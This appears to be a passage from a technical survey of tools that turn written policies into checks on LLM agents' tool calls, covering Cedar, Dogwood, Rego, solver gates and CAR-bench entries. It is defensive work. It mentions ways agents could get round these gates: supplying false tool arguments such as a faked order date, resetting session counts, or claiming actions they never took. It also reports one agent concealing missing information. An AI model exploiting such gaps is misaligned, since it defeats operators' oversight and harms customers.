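In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use a human-guided process in which a language model helps translate the policy into logical constraints on the tool's arguments and on facts the agent can observe. The Z3 solver checks these constraints before each tool call, and the system blocks any call that violates them. They report fewer violations on τ-bench with overall task accuracy maintained.

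The solver differs from an ordinary "if" statement mainly when a fact is missing. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy ticket booked 60 hours ago, and the system has no record of whether the airline cancelled the flight. The solver can check whether cancelling the ticket could comply with the policy or whether it could violate it, and it returns yes to both because the airline may or may not have cancelled the flight. A gate that allows any call that could comply will allow this one, while a gate that refuses any call that could violate the policy will refuse it. Whoever sets up the solver therefore determines the default when they choose which question to check, perhaps without realising it.

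The solver can't check whether the constraints match the policy, so a person has to. This is an advantage over generated tests, because the reviewer may know how the airline treats cabin changes and can ask when the text is unclear. However, the quality of the result depends on the reviewer's patience and ability to read logic. Reviewing a few dozen constraints is manageable, but an operator with hundreds of pages of policy would have to choose which constraints to read carefully.

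### A model that reads the conversation

Some clauses depend on what people said, which a database has no field for. In one of the FORGE airline tasks, a customer asks to cancel an accidental booking, learns that this is not a valid reason, and then gives the reason as a "change of plans" instead. A predicate that matches particular words may treat this as a new reason, although a reader of the whole conversation would see that the customer had only rephrased the old one.

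*PolicyGuard* (Yu et al., 2026) uses a frontier model to compile the policy into a checklist for each tool. A language model then applies the checklist to the full dialogue before every call that changes the database. This can cover clauses that NOMOS's predicates handle badly, such as those requiring the agent to explain the price before asking for confirmation, or to list every item the customer wants to change.

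The checks add time and expense to every conversation. Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard and found that their version made 347 model calls over 250 airline runs and lengthened the average run by 74%. These figures are a rough guide, because they come from a reimplementation by the makers of a competing product. Yu and colleagues also report that PolicyGuard's developers saw quality fall when they replaced the model doing the checking. An operator who changes that model therefore has to test the whole gate again, even if the policy is the same. The checking model also reads everything the customer writes, including the pressure and false claims that misled the agent.

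FORGE can combine ordinary rules with a language model that answers one narrow question. In a demonstration, a personal assistant shares someone's availability with an agent that serves their manager. One rule uses a model to check whether the draft reply gives reasons for being unavailable. The first draft mentions doctor's appointments and stress about a failed client pitch, so FORGE blocks it. The second gives only days and times. Palumbo and colleagues warn that this check is probabilistic, and that a single missed reason is a breach of privacy.

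Such a division would suit the airline too. Cabin class, booking time and payment method come from the database, so there is little reason to accept the expense and errors of using a model to judge them. A customer's reason for cancelling exists only in the conversation, so any system the airline chooses has to interpret language, even if it does so crudely with a keyword list.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses another omission, the steps an agent must take rather than the calls it must avoid. It compiles the policy into workflow graphs, tracks several open requests across the conversation and guides the agent to the next required step. This could catch an agent that refuses a request about a partly flown trip but never transfers the customer to a person. The paper reports that the share of tasks agents pass in all four of four attempts rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

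### What each check can detect

Nobody has run these methods on the same policy with the same list of known errors, so the following comparison is based on how the checks work rather than on measured detection rates. Yu and colleagues note that there are no figures for how many defects even FORGE's analyses found.

| Check | Malformed rule | Contradiction | Omitted clause | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
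| Comparing rules with tool schemas | Yes, for the faults it looks for | Some conflicts on the same tool | No | No |
| Replaying old conversations | If the rule blocks legitimate calls | If the conflict blocks legitimate calls | No | If the rule blocks most legitimate calls |
| Coverage | No | No | If no rule cites the clause | No |
| Entailment | No | No | No | If the rule goes further than its clause, but not if it falls short |
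| Analysing the rules for conflicts and reachable verdicts | Some, such as redundant rules | Yes, with limits on recursive rules | No | If a person compares the results with the policy |
| Tests generated by the translator's model | If a test runs the faulty part | If a test triggers both rules | If the model wrote an example for the clause | Coding mistakes, but not a shared misreading |
| Proof against a contract | Code that fails to meet the contract | If the contract cannot be met | If the contract includes the clause | Differences between code and contract, but not between contract and policy |
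| A person guiding the translation | If they notice | If they notice | If they compare clause by clause | Yes, unless they share the misreading |
| A model reading the dialogue at each call | No | No | If its checklist includes the clause | In individual calls, with errors that vary by model |

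## Translating plain-English access rules into Cedar and Rego

AWS sells a gate, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, that uses several of these checks. It came out of preview on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator describes a rule in English, and the service drafts it in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules.

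### Permit and forbid

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. The gateway allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* translates a sentence that lets the user `refund-agent` process refunds of less than $500. In simplified form, the Cedar rule is:

```
permit(principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
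when {
  principal.username == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a $450 refund through this rule. The gateway receives the tool call, its arguments, and a login token that identifies the user. It takes the username from the token and the amount from the call, finds that both conditions hold, and allows the refund. The gateway refuses a $600 refund because the condition on the amount is false and no other rule permits the call.

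The operator might add a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

| Refund | Age of order | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | 20 days | yes | no | allowed |
| $600 | 20 days | no | no | refused |
| $450 | 120 days | yes | yes | refused |

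The new rule reads the order date from the call's arguments, which the agent fills in. If the agent enters last week's date for a four-month-old order, the gateway allows the refund. AWS notes that a model can't alter the login token but does supply the tool inputs. The invented shop's `issue_refund` call doesn't include the order total or date, so a plain Cedar rule on this gateway can't check either one.

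Cedar's permit rules correspond to Singh's authorisations, and its forbid rules to his prohibitions. An operator can widen an agent's permissions by adding a permit rule, which NOMOS does not allow. Cedar has an `unless` clause, so a translator can copy an exception without negating it. GPT-3.5 reversed the contract clause at the negation step.

### Drafting and checking a rule

In the authoring service, a language model first drafts Cedar from the English rules. The service checks each draft against the tool schemas and rejects any that refers to a tool or argument that doesn't exist. Cedar Analysis, an automated reasoning tool, then turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that always allow, always refuse or can never apply. The errors it finds guide the next draft.

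AWS gives an example of a rule that allows refunds when the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer has two tiers, so the rule can never apply, and its writer presumably meant "or". Another rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

When an operator attaches rules to a gateway, the analysis also checks how they interact. In one example, a permit rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid rule always overrides the permit rule, which therefore has no effect. The service stops the operation and describes the problem.

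Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. One AWS rule permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive, which would alert an editor who had meant to tighten the rule.

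AWS says this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but gives no error rate or test set. A person still has to review the drafts. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes them after seven days unless someone turns them into policies.

### A valid rule with the wrong limit

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule that would pass all these checks and still be wrong. The stated requirements are that only the user John can process refunds and that refunds are limited to $500 or less. The Cedar rule has the condition `amount < 500`, so the gateway refuses John a refund of exactly $500, which the requirements allow.

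The refund tool exists and takes an amount, so the rule fits the schema. It allows some calls and refuses others, and it doesn't conflict with another rule. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the rule with the English requirement and notice the missing equals sign.

The units can also be wrong. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, `amount < 500` allows nothing above $4.99. The schema shows that the amount is a number, but not whether it is in dollars or cents.

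### Poor wording and missing decisions

AWS tells administrators that their English policies must be "clear and unambiguous" and lists sentences to avoid.

| Poor wording | AWS's correction |
|---|---|
| "Allow access to the refund tool" | Name the user |
| "Allow users to access data" | Say that users may view patient records |
| "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" | Set a limit of less than $10,000 |
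| "Allow when A or B and C" | Add brackets to show which conditions belong together |
| "Allow users with scope admin:write to update coverage" | Add that the insurance policy must be active and the coverage must be liability or collision |

Most of these corrections are policy decisions, because they need information that the original sentence doesn't contain. The sentence about updating coverage is clear, but the operator left out two conditions. A translator could turn it into a valid rule that permits too much, with no sign in the wording that anything was missing.

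### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each tool call on its own. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a separate open-source language whose rules can also depend on earlier tool calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* translates the rules of an imaginary bank. One of them requires a supervisor's approval, given within the last 30 minutes, for any refund over $500. In simplified form, the translation is:

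```
forbid issue_refund
  when    amount > 500
  unless  within the last 30 minutes, request_approval
          returned approved = true for the same charge_id
```

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on charge 71 at 14:00. At 14:10 the rule doesn't block a $700 refund on charge 71, but it blocks one on charge 72, because the charge numbers differ. By 14:45 the approval has expired, and the rule blocks a refund on charge 71 too. Other rules in the example add up transfers within a 12-hour period or count how many refunds the agent has attempted on an account within an hour.

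The authoring service can now also write content checks on free text. The bank rejects any dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. Its rule sends the description to Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS content-checking service, and refuses the filing if the service's confidence is at least 0.2. Such checks don't require Dogwood's new syntax, since Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes one in a Cedar rule.

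Access to earlier results also lets the gate rely less on the agent's claims. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, so the agent can't make up an account number. The shop could probably check an order's total against the result of `look_up_order` the same way.

The shop's rule about getting a customer's confirmation is harder to enforce this way, because the history contains tool calls rather than the conversation. The shop would need a confirmation tool that gets the answer directly from the customer.

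### The norms that Dogwood reaches

Dogwood mainly extends the conditions that permissions and prohibitions can have. For example, a rule can allow an agent to issue a refund after an approval, or forbid it from making a transfer once a running total reaches a limit.

It can also express a limited kind of sanction. One of AWS's rules blocks transfers for three minutes after the gateway refuses a balance lookup. The shop could write its sixth sentence in a similar way, so that the agent loses the refund tool after a refused refund. But Dogwood records a refused call and a failed tool as the same kind of event, so a database outage could trigger the penalty. The penalty would also be short, because the history covers only one session and each time window is limited to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

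Commitments still can't be expressed, though InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen as a future feature. The supervisor's approval resembles exercising a power, since it lifts a ban. But the rule doesn't specify who may approve a refund, so the approval tool has to enforce that.

The authoring service first splits a document into single rules and sets aside those it can't translate. AWS gives four examples:

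- Acting in the customer's best financial interest has no particular action or condition to check.
- Redacting a Social Security number requires changing a call, while a gate can only allow or refuse it.
- Banning wire transfers at weekends and on federal holidays requires a calendar that Dogwood lacks.
- Limiting a customer to ten transfers a day across all sessions requires a history that covers more than one session.

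The operator receives these rules in a separate list, which makes omissions easier to see. Each translated rule comes back with its source sentence. AWS acknowledges that validation doesn't confirm that a rule means what its author intended.

### Fewer checks on harder rules

Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support temporal conditions, so no comparable tool checks rules with these conditions for contradictions. For these rules, the service relies on the Dogwood compiler, which checks the syntax and confirms that every name exists in the schema.

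Mistakes in these rules can be subtle. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, makes it refuse the third.

AWS's descriptions of a "request" also differ. AWS says that the total in the bank's transfer rule includes every attempt, even one that the gateway refused. But the guide to temporal policies says that Dogwood records a request event for each authorised request and an error event for a refused one. If refused attempts count, a customer who is refused a $60,000 transfer because of a $50,000 cap cannot transfer even $100 for up to 12 hours afterwards. An operator would need to test which description is correct.

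The caller also chooses the session ID and can reset a count by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller. AWS gives no accuracy figure for translating English into either Dogwood or Cedar.

### Medical-record rules on recorded runs

Researchers outside AWS have tested a similar method. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) turned the instructions for a medical-record agent into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules, Cedar's tools checked them for invalid names and contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the rules matched the source text.

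The source was an 88-rule policy for MedAgentBench, a test in which agents read and update patient records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy with GPT-5.2's help and had coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of agents with and without that code, and counted a run as blocked if Cedar refused a call.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs blocked | Runs that tried to write | Blocked among those |
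|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Plain web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools and hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

On ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate among runs with writes as the stronger result, but a gate that refused every write would have scored slightly higher. Among ordinary runs with typed tools, Cedar also blocked 94 that contained no write, although Mondl and colleagues say such runs can't be blocked.

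Two rules fired most often, 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and the other requires confirmation for every write. Unlike a live agent, a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking the user and trying again. The test therefore doesn't show how much useful work the gate would prevent, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure it.

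They claim that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. As their main evidence, they say that Cedar's block rate was "consistently higher" than the rate at which agents broke the 23 hand-coded rules. But with plain web requests, Cedar's rate was lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72.0% against 78.0% on adversarial ones. Even a higher block rate could mean that the rules were too strict. Their results also don't show how many of the 88 rules the Cedar version covers.

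Of the 29 blocking Cedar rules that fired, Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed 14 from the earlier study's server code rather than from the English policy. Four sections of the policy, including those on clinical reasoning and refusing misuse, have no Cedar rules because a program would have to judge the agent's text to enforce them.

A base rule permits every call that no other rule forbids, which cancels Cedar's default deny. The confirmation rules depend on code outside Cedar that reads the conversation and sets a field called `pending_write_confirmed`. As in NOMOS, much of a rule's meaning is in the code that computes its condition.

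### Prose2Policy and Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for deciding access requests. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool built at Apple that translates English access rules into Rego. The tool first splits compound sentences, so a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules.

A language model then extracts six components from each rule: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. For the nurses' permission, the first four are "allow", "nurses", "read" and "prescriptions", and the other two are empty. The tool can compare these values with lists the organisation supplies, and it stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. It then writes Rego code that denies access by default, checks the code's style, compiles it and runs automatically generated tests.

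The decision can only be allow or deny, so the format covers authorisations and prohibitions but not the other three types. Purpose is useful in principle, since an organisation may allow access to records for treatment but not for marketing. But a gate can check only the purpose it receives. In Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules, the agent supplies the purpose, and the gate accepts "patient care" without being able to confirm it.

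Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested Prose2Policy on 485 statements from ACRE, an existing collection of access rules. Another tool had already picked out the statements, so the test did not measure how well Prose2Policy finds rules in a whole document. Prose2Policy accepted 389 of the statements and produced Rego that compiled for 371. The published compile rate of 95.3% counts only the accepted statements, and the rate for all 485 is 76.5%.

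The tool rejected the other 96 statements as ambiguous or lacking a clear intention to authorise, although the input file was supposed to contain only access rules. Under default deny, dropping a permission blocks legitimate work. If a prohibition is dropped, default deny still blocks the forbidden action unless another rule permits it.

Each compiled policy was then tested with a request it should allow (the positive test) and a request it should refuse (the negative test). When a language model wrote the tests, 305 of the 371 policies (82.2%) passed the positive test and 367 (98.9%) passed the negative one. The negative result is weak evidence that the translations were correct, because a policy that refuses everything would pass every negative test.

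Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on positive tests to badly generated tests rather than faulty rules. They report no manual check of the failures, but one comparison offers some support. When a rule-based generator produced the tests instead of a language model, the positive pass rate was only 62.1%, so the choice of generator affects the pass rate.

The tool derives both the policy and its tests from the same six components, so a misreading can enter both, as with ToolGuard's generated tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to have a separate model or a person help write the tests.

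## Duties to act: the policy of an in-car assistant

Gates that run Cedar, Dogwood or Rego rules can't enforce a commitment, because an agent breaks it by failing to act, which leaves no call to refuse. A program that checks commitments must determine when a duty began, what fulfills it and when it is due. The shop's rule about answering complaints within a day is clear only about the time allowed. The start is uncertain if a customer complains in the middle of a message about something else, and an automatic "we have received your message" may or may not count as an answer.

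In-car assistants are a good test because they have many duties that the driver never mentions. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies, and uses a language model to play the driver. Code checks compliance with 12 of the policies, and a language model judges the other seven. In an example on the benchmark's website, a driver asks for the sunroof to be half open. The agent opens the sunshade and then the sunroof, which leaves the car in the right state, but it fails the task because the policy required it to check the weather first.

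Kirmayr and colleagues found that GPT-5 checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some trials and skipped the check in others. They suggest that models can follow such rules but don't apply them reliably.

### Seven types of rule

In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) describe AgentGuardUtil, their entry in a competition based on CAR-bench. A language model drafts the spoken reply and any tool calls for each turn, and a separate program checks the whole draft before anything reaches the car or the driver. The program can therefore detect a missing call, which a gate that sees one call at a time cannot do.

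At the start of a conversation, a language model compiles the policy into rules and gives each rule one of seven types. Bouchekir and colleagues publish the type of only one rule, which is about windows. For the other types, the examples in this table are rules from the car's policy that fit the type's name.

| Rule type | Example | Nearest norm type | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
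| Precondition | The sunroof opens only if the sunshade is fully open or opens with it | Authorisation | The rule grants no permission, and the agent can meet the condition itself |
| Auto-action | When the air conditioning goes on, windows open more than 20% must close | Commitment | The agent's own call creates the duty |
| Confirmation | Opening the sunroof in rain requires a "yes" from the driver | Authorisation | The agent also has a duty to ask, and the driver's answer works like a power |
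| Prohibition | High beams cannot go on while the fog lights are on | Prohibition | "Cannot" may describe what the car blocks rather than what the agent may do |
| Disclosure | The driver must hear about a temperature gap of more than 3°C between seats | Commitment | The agent discharges it with words instead of a tool call |
| Constraint | High beams and fog lights must never be on together | Prohibition | It bans a state rather than an act |
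| Selection | A trip with several stops uses the fastest route by default | Commitment | It governs how the agent acts, and the driver's wishes override it |

None of the seven types covers sanctions, and powers appear only indirectly, through the driver's confirmation.

A ban on a state can be hard to classify because it can produce either a prohibition or a commitment, as the ban on having fog lights and high beams on together shows. If the fog lights are on and the driver asks for high beams, the agent must refuse, which is a prohibition. If the high beams are on and the driver asks for fog lights, the agent must switch the high beams off, which is a commitment.

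### Closing the windows

The window rule begins as a sentence that requires the agent, when it turns the air conditioning on, to "close all windows if they are open more than 20%". The compiler first produces a typed rule. A second pass adds an executable form, which a program can evaluate without a language model. In simplified notation:

```
typed rule 011
  type:         auto-action
  trigger:      set_air_conditioning
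  requirement:  close windows open more than 20%

executable form
  read tool:    get_vehicle_window_positions
  field:        window_*_position
  comparison:   >
  threshold:    20
  obligation:   open_close_window(<window>, 0)
```

The asterisk stands for the name of a window. The program reads the position of each window and puts the name of any window whose position is above 20 into the obligation.

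The first set of positions below comes from Bouchekir and colleagues. The second comes from a CAR-bench task that hides one window's position, and the obligations for that set follow from the published rule.

| Window | First state | Obligation | Second state | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 25% | Close | 25% | Close |
| Front passenger | 100% | Close | 20% | None |
| One rear window | 0% | None | 20% | None |
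| Other rear window | 10% | None | Unknown | None |

Suppose the draft in the first state only turns on the air conditioning. The program finds two missing calls, `open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)` and `open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)`, and returns the draft to the model with both calls listed. Once the model adds them, the program computes that both windows will be closed and approves the draft.

The program checks the state the car would be in after the draft's calls. If a draft turned on the air conditioning and opened every window to 50%, the program would require closing them all, even if they had been shut before. It would combine the four obligations into a single call that closes all the windows, because the benchmark compares the car's state with expected intermediate states.

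The rule produces no obligation for the unknown window in the second state, because an unknown position doesn't count as greater than 20. In the CAR-bench run, GPT-5 closed the driver's window, announced that the air conditioning was on, and said nothing about the rear window it couldn't check. The benchmark counts this as concealing missing information. Rule 011 would not catch the omission, because the agent read the window positions and closed the only window known to be open too far.

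*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026), another entry to the competition, handles missing values more cautiously. If the model's code tries to use an unknown value in a meaningful operation, the system stops and reports that information is missing. For the rear window, the assistant should then tell the driver that the car couldn't check it.

### When the duty starts and ends

Under the policy, turning on the air conditioning triggers the window duty. The published rule's trigger specifies the tool but not the argument "on", so turning the air conditioning off would also activate the rule.

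Once a rule's trigger has appeared anywhere in the conversation, the rule also stays active. Suppose a driver turns on the air conditioning with every window shut, and ten minutes later asks to open her window to 50%. Another clause allows this if the agent warns her about wasted energy and she confirms. But Rule 011 is still active, so the program would require the agent to close the window even after she confirms.

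The formula for missing calls can also end a duty too early, because it excludes any obligation that matches a call the agent has already made. Suppose the agent closes the driver's window when the air conditioning first goes on. The driver later turns the air conditioning off, opens the window to 40%, and turns the air conditioning on again. The policy now requires the agent to close the window a second time, but the first call is still in the history and already satisfies the formula.

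These cases follow from the published formulas, but the running program may handle them differently. A program could avoid them by recording each duty separately, opening a new record whenever the air conditioning goes on and closing that record when the windows reach the right positions.

*VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated driving environment, uses the car's state to decide whether an agent has met a cabin requirement. A requirement that is already met counts as fulfilled without a call. A statement by the agent doesn't count, nor does a call that fails to produce the required state. A related check in AgentGuardUtil rejects a reply such as "I have closed all windows" if the agent hasn't made a matching call.

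In the VehicleArena experiments, changes in the weather, daylight or map location trigger the requirements. Such requirements are harder to enforce than the air-conditioning rule, where a gate could block the call to turn on the air conditioning until the windows are closed. When it starts to rain, the agent may make no call, so a checker has to monitor the weather as well as the agent.

### Reminding, repairing and blocking

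When a draft leaves a duty unmet, AgentGuardUtil holds the draft and sends the exact missing calls back to the model with the evidence, such as "window_driver_position = 25 > 20". It leaves the repair to the model, which revises the draft. The program then checks the draft again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Bouchekir and colleagues run 25 further checks alongside the window rule and others like it. One holds the air-conditioning call until the agent has read the window positions. Another blocks a call that needs the driver's consent if the driver hasn't given it. A second language model reviews findings that the program marks as uncertain, but it can't dismiss the certain ones.

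A draft with an unmet duty can still reach the car. If a revised draft still has certain faults after the last round, the model, or possibly a stronger one, gets one more chance to fix them. The published algorithm then releases the result without checking it again. The design also ignores any check that crashes. Bouchekir and colleagues say that everything leaving the checker carries a guarantee, but that claim is too strong for an algorithm with no final step to refuse a faulty draft.

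Matveev instead builds the policy into the tools. When the model calls the tool for fog lights or windows, code inside the tool applies the relevant rule, whether or not the model follows it. Kirmayr and colleagues likewise suggest that a production car could leave some automatic adjustments to its own systems. This suits the air conditioning, since comparing a window position with 20 takes no judgement. But an automatic adjustment also repeats any mistake in the rule. Code that followed the published formula would close the window that the driver had asked to keep open.

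### Sentences that don't fit the executable form

Bouchekir and colleagues say that only some of the rules became executable, but they don't list or count them. The format allows one read tool, one pattern for field names, one comparison with a fixed value, and a tool call as the remedy. If the compiler can't validate the remedy's arguments, it drops the executable form and keeps the rule as advice.

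Several duties in the car's policy fit this format. When the agent turns on the fog lights, it must turn on the low beams if they are off. When it turns on the front defroster, it must raise the fan speed to level 2 if it is lower. The defroster clause also requires the agent to turn on the air conditioning, which triggers the window rule. A single request can therefore take two rounds of revision, one to add the air conditioning and another to close the windows.

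The rule about temperature gaps doesn't fit, because it compares one seat's temperature with the others' instead of with a fixed value, and its remedy is a spoken warning. The sunroof rule requires a weather check and then the driver's consent, so it depends on the conversation as well as the state of the car. AgentGuardUtil checks for consent separately by looking for a question that the driver answered with "yes".

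Rules about when to ask a question are even harder to check. The policy requires the agent to resolve an ambiguous request using the driver's preferences and the state of the car, and to ask the driver only if several options remain. Bouchekir and colleagues note that code can check whether the agent asked, but not whether it needed to.

### Results on the hidden tasks

The organisers tested each entry on 30 hidden tasks, with three trials per task. AgentGuardUtil used Claude Opus 4.8 to draft its turns.

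| | AgentGuardUtil | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in all three trials | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Average success in a single trial | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tokens per trial | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

On the main measure, passing all three trials, the difference is one task out of 30. Bouchekir and colleagues don't name the baseline's model, so some or all of the difference could come from the choice of model. They also report no ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time), so the results can't show whether any improvement came from the executable duties or from the other checks.

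AgentGuardUtil passed all three trials on 70% of the tasks with missing tools or information, 50% of the ordinary tasks and 40% of the ambiguous ones. The ordinary tasks are the most relevant to duties such as closing windows, but the paper has no baseline figure for them.

Bouchekir and colleagues conclude that making more of the policy executable would make the agent more consistent, but the other entries give mixed evidence. Matveev's system passed all three trials on 60.0% of the tasks with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' baseline on the same model, and it passed the same share with GPT-5.5. But Matveev also changed how the agent makes its calls, so coded policies may not explain the whole gain.

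The winning entry in the open track, *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), relied on written guidance. A language model compared successful and failed runs and rewrote a collection of instructions, and the agent selected the relevant ones at each turn. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the agent passed all three trials on 70% of the hidden tasks. The entries used different models, so their scores don't show whether written guidance works better than compiled rules.

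### Keeping someone informed

A disclosure duty is easiest to check when a single statement fulfills it. Matveev's system records a duty to mention a toll road or a large temperature gap and adds the warning to the reply only if the model left it out. The duty arises during the turn and ends with the reply.

No single message completes a duty to "keep the customer informed" about a delayed order. The shop could replace it with a duty to send a message within an hour of any change to the delivery date, and a second duty to send one at least every two days until the parcel arrives. A program could check both. However, the shop would have to choose those intervals, and an agent could satisfy the second duty by repeatedly sending "no news yet".

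Something outside the agent must track deadlines that fall after the conversation ends. AgentGuardUtil checks duties only when the agent drafts a turn. If a customer complains at 10:00 on Monday and the conversation ends five minutes later, the agent drafts nothing that would trigger a check before the reply is due on Tuesday. Matveev's system can hold an action that needs confirmation until the user's next turn, but it keeps the pending action in memory and loses it if the program restarts.

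The shop would need to keep a permanent record of the complaint, its deadline and the kind of reply required. A timer could check for that reply at 09:00 on Tuesday and, if there was none, restart the agent or alert an employee.

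## Governance documents: extracted rules and hand-written policy cards

Governance documents are the laws, standards and company-wide principles that apply to an organisation's use of AI. They are mostly more abstract than a rule about car windows, which refers to something an agent can do with a tool. They require someone to assess risks, keep records or protect sensitive data, and seldom mention a tool. An operator can use software to extract rules from these documents, or have people write the rules in a machine-readable file from the start.

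### Six steps from prose to record

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that extracts rules from governance documents. The pipeline first splits a document into paragraphs, because single sentences left out qualifiers that appeared nearby. An optional filter then keeps passages with signs of a rule, such as "must", a deadline or a cross-reference.

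In the third step, a language model writes each rule as a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Another model call checks for faults, such as a requirement that conflicts with its own exception, and a repair call makes minimal edits. An optional solver check looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing. The remaining steps merge duplicates, mark the testable rules, and generate example prompts for some of them.

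A record lists the source clause, the actor, the hazard, any conditions and exceptions, the requirement and the kinds of evidence that could show compliance. It has no field for the type of norm. The conditions, exceptions and requirement are English phrases, which a gate can't evaluate. Datla and colleagues describe the records as input for other enforcement tools, so someone still has to supply the predicates and bindings.

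### A permission that became a duty

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if they met several conditions. Condition (a) required that other data be inadequate for the purpose, and condition (f) required providers to explain in their records why it was inadequate.

The pipeline extracted a rule from each condition. The first would look roughly like this, with every field except the source, actor and requirement filled in for illustration:

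```
source:       EU AI Act, Article 10(5)(a)
actor:        provider
data:         sensitive personal data
condition:    provider uses the data to detect bias
exceptions:   none
requirement:  verify and document that other data
              would not suffice
evidence:     signed statement
```

The Act authorises the processing only once certain conditions hold, but the record states a commitment to justify it. A provider could use the data in March, write the justification in June and arguably satisfy the record, even if the conditions didn't hold in March. If the model left the record's condition empty, even providers that never use the data would have to justify using it.

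The pipeline then classified the two rules as the same obligation and merged them, although they differ. A provider whose records give a plausible but false reason satisfies (f) but violates (a). That provider would pass a check against the merged rule if the rule kept only the wording about records.

To get a checkable permission, an operator would have to bind the rule to a tool, such as an invented one that loads datasets:

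```
refuse load_dataset(d)
    if sensitive(d) and not approved_justification(d)
```

The gate could confirm that someone had approved a justification, but not that the justification was true.

### Agreement with human-written rules

Datla and colleagues tested the pipeline on parts of the AI Act, HIPAA (the US health-privacy rule), a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. Two people independently wrote rules for a sample of passages from each document, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

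| Document | Extracted rules | Marked testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Coverage | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Only 45 of the 385 rules (12%) can be tested from a system's inputs and outputs, the evidence closest to what a gate receives. Most of the 45 come from HIPAA, which regulates particular uses of data. The other testable rules need evidence such as logs, configuration files or a person's statement.

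Coverage is the share of passages with a human-written rule for which the pipeline produced any rule. The pipeline missed 45% of those passages in the AI Act and about a quarter in HIPAA and the Microsoft standard. Field similarity rates how closely the contents of the rules match on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly using a language model as the judge. The scores of 0.24 to 0.30 are hard to reconcile with Datla and colleagues' claim that their rules closely match the human ones. Even if those averages count missed passages as zeros, the passages with an extracted rule would average only about 0.34 to 0.44.

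The task is hard for people too. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

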